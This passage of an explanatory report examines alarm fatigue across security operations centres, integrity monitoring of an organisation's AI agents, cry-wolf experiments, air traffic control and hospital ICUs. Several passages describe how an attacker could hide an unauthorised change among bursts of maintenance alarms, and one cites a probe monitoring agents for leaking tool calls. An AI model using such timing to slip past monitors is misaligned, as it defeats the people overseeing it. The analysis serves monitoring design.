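Silencing can make the workload manageable while precision is still low. If each alarm took five minutes to check, 36,000 of them would take 3,000 hours a year, more than one person could work. The 361 alarms left after 99% silencing would take about 30 hours. Anyone could check that many, roughly one a day, but they would still find a real one only once a year. Axelsson believed that low precision would lead a security officer to ignore alarms even when there was time to investigate them all, though he knew of no experiments on this in computer security.

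The calculation also assumes that silencing never hides the unauthorised change. Suppose that, at 99.9%, it hid one such change in ten. On average, 1 alarm in 41 would then be real instead of 1 in 37. Staff would be unlikely to notice the difference, even though a tenth of attacks would pass without an alarm. An organisation therefore can't judge a method of silencing by precision alone.

### Four years of alarms at one security operations centre

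*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how alarms divide among those three categories in practice. It analysed 115,617,526 network alarms from the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The alarms date from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap in late 2020. The centre received an average of about 134,000 alarms a day before the gap and 24,000 a day after it, when it had better-tuned rules and automatically blocked some suspicious addresses.

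Yang and colleagues sorted only the 14.4 million alarms from the second period, December 2020 to July 2022, into categories:

| Category | Alarms | Share | How the researchers assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | The addresses and date matched an incident report |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | The automatic system had blocked the address, and they found no benign explanation |
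| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | It matched rules and lists of permitted activity that they wrote with two of the centre's analysts |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | It fitted none of the other categories |

Precision was moderate or low, depending on which alarms count as real. At least 27% were real if failed attempts count, but only about 1 in 13,000 were if the attack had to succeed. Axelsson's two intrusions a day were attempts, so the higher figure is closer to his definition. The lower figure may be more useful to an analyst deciding which alarms need work, since the automatic system had already dealt with the failed attempts.

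The figure for successful attacks is based on only three attacks in the second period, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alarms. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Without that attack, about one alarm in 1.1 million would have come from a successful attack.

The other categories are uncertain too. Yang and colleagues counted an alarm as a benign trigger only if they had clear evidence, so 49% is a minimum. The unknown alarms could include more benign triggers, failed attempts or even unnoticed attacks. Some "failed attempts" weren't hostile either. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. About two fifths of the alarms that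 the system handled automatically were benign triggers, even though its designers meant it to block only clear signs of attack.

The benign triggers also included more than maintenance. The largest sources were security tests by outside companies, with 2.7 million alarms, and failures in the monitoring system's own logging, with 2.6 million. Another 1.4 million came from outside web addresses the centre hosted for joint projects. These were network alarms, so the study gives no rate for changes to files, keys or AI agents.

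Data from one site cannot show what share of alarms is benign elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues do not expect their percentages to hold for every SOC. This centre lets researchers connect to parts of its network from anywhere in the world, which most companies do not allow, and the team had no access to alarms from other tools, such as those running on individual computers. The data do show that permitted activity can set off thousands of times as many alarms as successful attacks, at a working SOC with tuned rules. Reducing the number of alarms would not have been enough to fix the centre's monitoring, because four of the eleven successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 set off no relevant network alarm.

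### Bursts of maintenance alarms

Annual totals and daily averages don't show how unevenly such alarms arrive. The 36,000 alarms in the example average 99 a day. But if the organisation makes each change to all 500 agents at once, it gets 500 alarms on each of 72 days and none from maintenance on the other 293.

Real updates can be just as concentrated. *SLEUTH* (2018), a paper on reconstructing attacks from computer logs, describes a test on four Linux servers over several days of ordinary use. One upgrade on one server changed 110 software packages, and several thousand program and script files changed during the test. The SLEUTH system raised no alarms about them because the researchers had given it a rule to treat the standard update program as trusted. A file monitor without such a rule could have reported every changed file.

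At the supercomputing centre, about a sixth of all alarms in the 20-month period came from authorised scans for a single security flaw. Outside companies that worked with the SOC ran these scans, mostly in early 2022, after the discovery of a serious vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Alarms on individual machines were even less regular. The average machine had 0.14 alarms in a four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65, so most windows had none and a few had very many.

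Alarms about AI agents can cluster as well. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a test of a probe that flags an agent's tool calls when they seem likely to leak information. If the probe had flagged calls independently at its nominal rate of 5%, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag. Only 59% did, because flags tended to occur in the same episodes. An operator halting every flagged episode could not calculate how many halts to expect from the rate per call.

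Bursts also make precision vary from day to day. In the example with 72 update days, an unauthorised change on a quiet day would set off the only alarm, and anyone who checked it would find the attack. On an update day, its alarm would be one of 501. An attacker who picked a day at random would have an 80% chance of picking a quiet one, but an attacker who knew the update schedule could choose an update day. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that similarly advises defeating burglar alarms during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

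## Do people respond less to alarms that are usually false?

People often respond less to alarms that are usually false, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments, the effect is strong when people have no way to check an alarm but nearly disappears when they can check it in a few seconds. A study of air traffic controllers did not find the effect in their responses to real alerts.

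Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to support his view that people would ignore such alarms, but psychologists had already studied other kinds of alarm. Their results help distinguish four possible explanations.

Habituation is the tendency to react less to any signal that repeats. If it causes the effect, people should ignore more alarms as they hear more of them, whether or not they can check them. If the cause is loss of trust, each false alarm lowers a person's opinion of the whole system, so they should also trust it less when it is silent. If the cause is overload, people have too much else to do and should respond normally once their workload falls. Finally, ignoring an alarm may be a reasonable response to low odds, in which case people's responses should depend on the chance that the alarm is real and on how bad a mistake would be for them.

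### When an alarm is worth checking

The fourth explanation leads to a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of checking it and L the loss from missing a real attack. Checking costs c whether or not the alarm is real. Ignoring the alarm costs nothing if it is false and L if it is real, so the average cost of ignoring it is p × L. Checking is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than c, or:

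p > c / L

In the organisation with 500 AI agents, 1 alarm in 36,001 was real. If a five-minute check costs $5 and a missed attack would cost $1 million, c / L is 1 in 200,000, so staff should check every alarm. If a missed attack would cost only $100,000, c / L is 1 in 20,000 and the checks cost more than they save. Once the organisation has silenced 99% of its maintenance alarms, 1 in 361 of the remaining alarms is real, and checking is worthwhile in both cases.

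The rule assumes that a check always exposes an attack in time to prevent the whole loss. If checks prevent only a share q of the loss on average, the threshold rises to c / (q × L). A hurried check that an attacker can easily pass is therefore worth less, even though it takes less time.

Both c and L can also differ between the organisation and its staff. An employee who checks an alarm gives up their own time, while the organisation bears most of the loss from a missed attack. An employee can therefore have good reason to ignore alarms even when doing so harms the organisation. The same rule covers overload, because c is higher when a five-minute check delays urgent work.

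### Matching responses to the odds

In an early experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). About 90% of the students answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none, as everyone would if they followed the rule exactly and treated identical alarms identically.

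Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the real alarms from the false ones. Suppose 25% of alarms are real. Someone who ignores them all makes the right decision 75% of the time. Someone who matches the probability by answering a random quarter of them is right only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time, and misses three quarters of the real ones. If missing a real alarm is much worse than answering a false one, the best strategy is to answer them all.

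Matching would lead staff to miss nearly every real alarm at the precision typical of integrity alarms. If the organisation's staff received 361 alarms a year and one was real, they would investigate about one, with a 1 in 361 chance of picking the real one. The experiments did not test alarms that were so rarely true, so people might respond to them differently.

A later series of experiments, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), tested a wider range and found less matching. In it, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. In different groups, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. After the students practised, the researchers told them exactly how reliable the system was.

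In the first experiment, students could not check an alarm before deciding whether to act on it. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best strategy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than half were real. When the share of real alarms was low, the average response rates looked like probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are real. When 10% of alarms were real, students answered about 16% of them in the second half of the session. But individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A manager who knew only a team's average response rate could not tell whether everyone was skipping some alarms or a few people were skipping almost all of them.

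In the other three experiments, the students could check an alarm against accurate data. The table shows the results for the groups whose alarms were real only 10% of the time.

| Experiment | Students in all groups | Checking an alarm | Response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignored most alarms |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked almost all alarms |
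| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms; one student in 12 ignored more than 80% |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms; three students in 12 ignored more than 90% |

Habituation does not explain this pattern well. The alarms were as unreliable in the second experiment as in the first, but the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check them. Students in the second experiment also ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second half of the session than in the first half. Overload clearly contributed, since the effect returned when students had an extra task, but only for the least reliable alarms. When 30% of the alarms were real, even students with the extra task checked most of them.

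The students were more cautious than their pay justified. Ignoring an alarm that is 10% likely to be real carries the same risk of a mistake as acting on one that is 90% likely to be real, and the penalties were equal. Yet students who could check usually checked the 10% alarms and often acted on the 90% alarms without checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that missing a real fault felt worse to the students than reacting to a false alarm. The extra checks took time, and students with unreliable alarms completed fewer supply orders than in the first experiment.

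The results of these experiments are encouraging for quick checks, but the conditions were favourable. The longest sessions had two blocks of about 13 minutes after training, at least one alarm in ten was real, and a completed check always showed correctly whether the alarm was real. Someone who investigates a changed file may spend much longer on it and still be unsure.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

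Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. This distinction helps to test the trust explanation. If a system raises many false alarms but never misses a fault, people have good reason to doubt only its alarms. If the false alarms make them doubt its silence too, they may have lost trust in the system as a whole.

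Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found signs of such a spillover in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They split 32 students into four groups and had them steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

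Students with the false-alarm-prone system still reported 93% of the failures that it caught, but they took an average of 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for those with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before responding. These students also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge when they didn't need to.

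A general loss of trust could explain this, but Dixon and colleagues also offer other explanations. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the steering, or students may have watched the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed failures, so a comparison between the two may partly measure how noticeable the errors were.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, asked 68 people to monitor simulated drones with a collision warning system whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error, but participants complied less with the system that raised false alarms and relied less on the one that missed collisions. Falling trust alone can't explain this difference. Participants seem to have adjusted to the particular mistakes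 the system made, as the low-odds explanation predicts. Manzey and colleagues likewise found no clear sign that false alarms made their students doubt the system when it was silent.

People do not adjust perfectly, though. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), where Meyer first suggested the distinction, students partly adapted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to warnings that were not valid.

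People's other work also improves when they ignore alarms and suffers when they check them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as more of them became false, and did better at a task that resembled flying. The students in the first chemical plant experiment also completed more orders when their alarms were unreliable. But those in the study by Dixon and colleagues checked the alarms and steered worse. A team that seems to cope well with many false alarms may therefore be ignoring them.

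### Students sorting intrusion alarms

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 52 participants had to decide which alarms from a simulated security system to pass to a senior analyst. They were recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each alarm showed that the same user had logged in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. Participants had a guide to recognising harmless causes, such as a private network that disguises a user's location.

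Every participant judged 50 alarms. For one group, half of them were false, and for the other, 86% were. The researchers excluded one participant who had failed an attention check, then compared the groups:

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Effect size (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks passed on, median | 83% | 86% | 0.27, not significant |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% | 0.71 |
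| Time to finish, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | 0.56 |

The base rate accounts for most of the large drop in the second row, rather than any harm false alarms did to people's judgement. Judging by the average scores, participants in both groups passed on roughly a quarter of the false alarms they saw, but the second group saw 43 false alarms and seven real ones, while the first saw 25 of each. If someone from the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the same skill, only about 31% of the alarms they passed on would have been real.

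The experiment also doesn't rule out an increase in missed attacks. The medians were similar, but the mean share of attacks passed on fell from 78% to 69%. With only seven real attacks per person in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Nor could it show whether people would stop looking at alarms, because the task required a decision on every one.

Participants with more false alarms spent 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 in the other group, and this difference is clearer evidence of a change in behaviour. Layman and Roden suggest that these participants saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. In a 2012 experiment that they cite, Dutt and colleagues trained people on alarms that were real either 52% or 12% of the time, then gave everyone the same test. Those who had seen more real attacks in training caught more attacks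 and raised fewer false alarms. People who receive mostly false alarms may therefore become worse at recognising a real one, even if they check every alarm carefully.

People may also start missing a larger share of real threats only when those threats are very rare. Layman and Roden contrast their result with a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Integrity alarms can easily be false more than 99% of the time.

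### Real alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in records of 495 alerts from actual operations (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at different control centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

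Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Either would be expected if false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts. Often the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

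*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a Federal Aviation Administration report, compared recordings of controllers' radio calls with 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% of those at facilities nearer airports. None of these cases led to a reportable loss of separation. Of the aircraft in conflict alerts that did receive a response, 67% received it before the alert began.

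Unlike the students in Manzey's first experiment, controllers watch the aircraft on radar throughout their shift, so they have independent information about each conflict and can check an alert with little extra effort. They also know that ignoring a real conflict could kill hundreds of people. With a very small c and an enormous L, the rule favours checking even if almost every alert is false. The result is evidence against the idea that false alarms always make people stop responding, but it is compatible with the low-odds explanation.

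When the aircraft's paths were harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied less with its alerts. This hints at what might happen when people have poorer information.

The study has limits too. More than half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than most integrity monitors achieve. By contrast, experts at a West African control centre judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Wickens and colleagues also compared few centres. An earlier version of their analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), puts the number at five, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

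Researchers also disagree about what to do. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to how the system detects conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and urged the agency to make reducing these alerts a top priority. They feared that frequent interruptions would add to controllers' workload and eventually make them less responsive, although their data did not show this.

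An accident investigation found that someone at one facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. An unneeded alarm can be loud enough to disrupt other work, and the c / L rule doesn't account for that disruption. A person may be willing to check every important alarm and still have a strong reason to silence the device that produces them.

### What known maintenance changes

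Most of these experiments used false alarms caused by detector errors. Alarms from authorised maintenance have a real but benign trigger, so they give people less reason to distrust the monitor. A driving simulator study by Lees and Lee (2007), *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, suggests that this difference matters. It compared random collision warnings that drivers could not explain with unnecessary but understandable ones, given in situations that the system classified as dangerous but the driver did not. Only the random warnings reduced trust and compliance. The understandable ones encouraged drivers to comply with later warnings.

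The closest match to maintenance in the air traffic data is a flight that controllers have arranged in advance. Military exercises, training flights and some helicopter flights can set off alerts even though everyone involved knows the plan. These and similar special flights made up 52% of the aircraft in conflict alerts between airports. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought controllers were right not to respond to alerts about pre-arranged flights, but noted that controllers still had to look at each alert and decide whether to respond.

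The low odds that an alarm is real seem to best explain how people respond to alarms from known maintenance. Someone who has just installed a patch has good reason to expect the resulting alarms, and may ignore them without being habituated to alarms or distrusting them. If this explanation is right, the same person would investigate an identical alarm on a day with no planned changes, whereas habituation would make them less likely to respond on either day. None of these experiments tested this with authorised changes, and their sessions of an hour or so were too short to rule out habituation over months of daily alarms.

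The odds that an alarm is false depend on what the recipient knows. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 working security analysts six sets of real alarms from their own organisation. One set came from a scheduled security scan. The researchers classed it as trivial for an analyst who knew about the scanner, which the company's equipment list identified, but worth investigating for one who did not. Across all six sets, 83% of the analysts' decisions were correct, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. An analyst who correctly dismisses an alarm may therefore not have established that the activity was authorised.

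When one update sets off hundreds of alarms at once, overload makes the problem worse. Each check delays the others, so checking an alarm becomes more burdensome just when the recipient has the most reason to expect it to be false.

An attacker can exploit this reasoning. In the example of 500 agents, suppose the year's one attacker picks a day at random. An alarm on one of the 72 update days then has about a 1 in 183,000 chance of being real. With a $5 check and a possible loss of $500,000, checking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 100,000, so staff can reasonably ignore the alarm. If the attacker knows the schedule and always picks an update day, the chance rises to 1 in 36,001 and staff should check every alarm. The 500 maintenance alarms would look the same in either case, so staff couldn't tell from them which kind of attacker they faced.

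## What have hospitals learned about alarm fatigue?

Hospital staff set off about a quarter of intensive care alarms while washing, moving or treating patients. Most of these alarms need no action, which makes them the closest medical match for alarms from authorised maintenance. Nurses often take several minutes to answer an alarm, but studies conflict on whether recent false alarms slow them down. Hospitals know how to remove many needless alarms, but there is much less evidence that patients fare better afterwards.

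A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. Chambrin, Ravaux and colleagues (1999), in *Multicentric study of monitoring alarms in the adult intensive care unit (ICU)*, listed about 40 alarms that staff could switch on for an intensive care patient with a ventilator, a machine that supports breathing. Pumps and other devices added more.

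### Where the 80% to 99% figure comes from

Articles on alarm fatigue often state that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) takes this range from an earlier publication. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) gives a range of 86% to 99.5%. Studies that did their own counts found rates from 72% to more than 99%, partly because researchers disagreed about which alarms had been needed.

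In 1994, Lawless published one of the earliest counts, a week of alarms from a 16-bed children's ICU, each classified by the staff member who silenced it. According to Fernandes and colleagues, only 119 of the 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment. Other studies used different criteria. Chambrin and colleagues counted an alarm as needed if staff did anything in response, even moving a sensor. In a 2009 study of an ICU in Utah, reprinted in Görges's dissertation *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (2011), a qualified person had to act within five minutes for an alarm to count. AHRQ PSNet's *Intensive care unit alarms* (2010), a summary on the US government's patient safety site, reports that Siebig and colleagues assessed whether cardiovascular alarms were clinically relevant.

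Bonafide and colleagues filmed patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). They counted an alarm as needed if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes their later, larger study at the same hospital.

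| Study | Patients | When an alarm counted as needed | Share not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless | Children's ICU | Treatment changed | 94.5% |
| Chambrin and colleagues | Five adult ICUs | Staff did anything in response | 72% |
| Görges | Adult ICU | A qualified person acted within five minutes | 77% |
| Siebig and colleagues | ICU, cardiovascular alarms only | Clinically relevant | 85% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, first study | Children's ICU | Staff acted or should have acted | 87% |
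| Bonafide and colleagues, first study | Children's ward | Staff acted or should have acted | 99% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, later study | Children's ward | Judged to need action | 99.6% |

Several of these definitions are partly circular. Lawless, Chambrin and Görges judged alarms by how staff responded, so an alarm that staff wrongly ignored counted as unnecessary. Any emergencies that nurses missed because of alarm fatigue would have raised the measured share of false alarms. Bonafide and colleagues reduced this problem by having a physician review the recordings and count the alarms that should have led to action.

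Their first study also recorded whether each alarm was accurate, so we can roughly separate detector errors from benign triggers. In the children's ICU, 24% of alarms were detector errors, 63% were accurate but needed no action, and 13% needed action. On the ward, the shares were 61%, 38% and 1%. Perfect sensors would have removed most of the needless alarms on the ward but only 28% of those in the ICU. Of the ICU's heart-rate alarms, 95% were accurate but only 1% needed action.

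### Alarms that staff set off themselves

Chambrin and colleagues paid experienced nurses to observe shifts at five ICUs in northern France and write down the cause and result of every alarm. In 1,971 hours between November 1996 and February 1998, the nurses recorded 3,188 alarms from 131 patients. Staff caused 23.7% of them by handling the patient or equipment, a share similar to the 26.5% in Lawless's records. Technical problems caused 17.5%, and the patients caused the other 58.8%, often by coughing or moving.

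Staff took no action after 84% of the alarms they had caused, but they did act after the other 16%, or about 120 alarms. Chambrin and colleagues don't list these actions separately, and many may have been as simple as putting a sensor back. Staff acted on about 31% of the alarms they had not caused. An alarm caused by a colleague handling the patient was therefore roughly half as likely to need action as other alarms, but the chance was still well above zero.

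The alarms that staff caused did not look milder than others. Chambrin and colleagues called an alarm "vital" if the reading was far outside the normal range, such as a heart rate below 60 or above 140. Staff caused 28% of the vital alarms and 22% of the less urgent ones. The difference was larger for arterial blood pressure, where staff caused 54 of 140 vital alarms and 22 of 153 less urgent ones. A hospital could not have filtered out the alarms caused by routine care by dropping the least severe ones.

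Staff-caused alarms also clustered around routine work. The seven-hour morning shift had 41% of them, while the evening shift and the longer night shift each had 29.5%.

All the monitors had a key that silenced the sound for two minutes and left the visual alarm on. Chambrin and colleagues estimated that staff could have avoided 20% of audible alarms by pressing it before they handled a patient. That figure is the staff-caused alarms that needed no action (84% of them) as a share of all alarms. The estimate holds only if staff press the key every time and never need longer than two minutes. The key would also have silenced the alarms that did lead to action, and any unrelated alarm that started during the pause. Chambrin and colleagues saw no additional risk to the patient because the visual alarm would stay on. Someone who has just pressed the key is also usually standing beside the patient,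 whereas an administrator who silences file alarms during an update may not be watching the files.

Some nurses have trouble silencing a monitor correctly. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), Sowan, Staggers and colleagues gave 30 ICU nurses a simulated patient and the type of monitor they used at work. Twenty-four paused the blood pressure alarm while an arterial line was inserted, and 26 found out how long the pause would last. Only 12 correctly disconnected the portable monitor and put the bedside one on standby, which keeps it from sounding while the patient is elsewhere.

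Forgetting to silence a monitor can make staff less likely to respond to later alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies, cites a finding that alarms from empty rooms or disconnected patients can cut response rates by up to half. Forgetting to turn alarms back on can be much worse. In one case the review describes, staff turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and never turned them back on. The patient developed breathing problems that nobody noticed, and died. Unlike an off switch, a silence key that expires after two minutes protects against this mistake.

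### Short delays and knowledge of nursing tasks

In the study that Görges reprints, an observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of ICU patients on ventilators and recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Staff acted on 23% of them. Another 36% were "ineffective", meaning no qualified person was present or came in response. The remaining 41% were "ignored". In most of these cases, a qualified person was in the room but did nothing about the alarm.

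AHRQ PSNet's *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (2011) compares alarm fatigue to the way clinicians ignore computer reminders that appear too often or matter too little. However, clinicians may ignore some alarms simply because they expect them, as a nurse clearing a patient's airway expects the ventilator to sound.

The median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and many stopped when the reading returned to normal. Görges and his co-authors calculated that monitors could avoid 67% of the 934 ineffective and ignored alarms by waiting 19 seconds before sounding. They also found that clearing the airway, washing, repositioning and mouth care had caused 152 needless ventilator alarms, which a system could hold back if it detected those tasks. Together, the two changes would reduce the 934 alarms to 274.

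The delay accounts for most of this reduction. On its own, it would leave about 307 needless alarms, so detecting nursing tasks would remove only about 33 more. Most of the alarms those tasks caused must have been short enough for the delay to remove anyway.

If no useful alarms were lost, precision would rise from 23% to about 51%. But the delay would also remove any useful alarm that lasted less than 19 seconds, and the rest would sound 19 seconds later. These are calculations from recorded alarms, and nobody in the study tried the changes on patients.

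*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors at a newborn unit in Kenya lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers inferred from this that many were unwarranted, but they did not check each alarm against the baby's condition.

A delay would help much less with integrity alarms, because a patched file stays changed, while a patient's heart rate often returns to normal within seconds. Pump alarms in the Utah ICU are a closer match, since they always continued until someone dealt with them, and staff acted on 83% of those from infusion pumps. Delaying an integrity alarm would help only if something useful happened during the wait, such as a change record arriving. Information about what staff were doing added little in the ICU because the delay had already removed most of the same alarms. It would matter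 far more for integrity alarms, where waiting alone does almost nothing.

### How quickly nurses respond

Much of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from nurses' self-reports. In a review that included studies regardless of quality, Bråberg and colleagues cite one study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, and another in which 87% said alarms interfered with their work. Such surveys show that nurses find alarms a burden, but they can't show how much alarm fatigue delays a nurse's arrival at the bedside.

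In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues tested whether needless alarms slow nurses' responses. They filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in an ICU and half on an ordinary ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

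| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | ICU: half answered within | ICU: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

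In the ICU, nurses took longer to respond at each higher level of exposure to needless alarms. On the ward, after 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms slightly faster than they did after fewer than 30, but left a quarter of them for almost an hour or longer, a split that an average would hide. In Bonafide and colleagues' statistical model, response times rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in the ICU and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The highest-exposure groups were small, with 27 alarms in the ICU and 58 on the ward, and neither differed significantly from the middle group.

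The study was also too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker or more restless than one who sets off ten, and that child's nurse may be busier. Bonafide and colleagues described the result as consistent with alarm fatigue and called for a larger study that could test other explanations.

They carried out such a study between July 2014 and November 2015. It covered 100 children and 38 nurses in one unit, with 551 hours of video according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. This time they adjusted for several factors at once, and the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response times. The overall median was 10.4 minutes. Healio lists several factors that did make a difference:

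| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes for more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes for a year or more |
| Patient with earlier alarms that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes for patients without them |

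Nurses came sooner when they had fewer patients, when the alarm type suggested mortal danger, and when the same child had recently needed help. These results fit with overload and with a reasonable response to the low odds that an alarm is serious. Bonafide and colleagues likewise suggest that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. The results do not support the idea that each burst of false alarms makes a nurse slower for the next couple of hours.

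Nurses may still habituate over a longer period. Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, which could mean that months of false alarms had dulled their reactions, or that they had learned that only about one alarm in 235 on their unit needed action. Either explanation fits the results, and experienced nurses might also have had different patients or duties.

Evidence from emergency departments also suggests that staff keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, for problems such as loose sensors. Staff confirmed the most severe clinical alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour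 added one second to the median for the most severe alarms, while only about five extra alarms an hour added a second for the less severe ones.

Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button at the bedside, which they can do without examining the patient, so the average of 11 seconds may not show how quickly they attended to patients. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were false, so their result concerns only the volume of alarms. A department with as many alarms but fewer false ones might respond differently. In interviews, some staff believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, while others thought that frequent alarms delayed them. One physician described alarms that nobody answered because each person assumed someone else was responsible.

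### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related "sentinel events", its term for unexpected deaths and other serious harm. According to Sowan and colleagues' simulation study, the US Food and Drug Administration has also attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. In the agency's database of medical device incidents, patient monitors account for more alarm-related deaths than any other device.

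Incident databases can't establish how often alarm fatigue kills patients. They contain only reported events, and calculating a rate would also require the number of patients monitored. Investigators also have to infer why someone missed an alarm, because the record looks the same whether a nurse had stopped paying attention, was busy with another emergency or couldn't hear the alarm.

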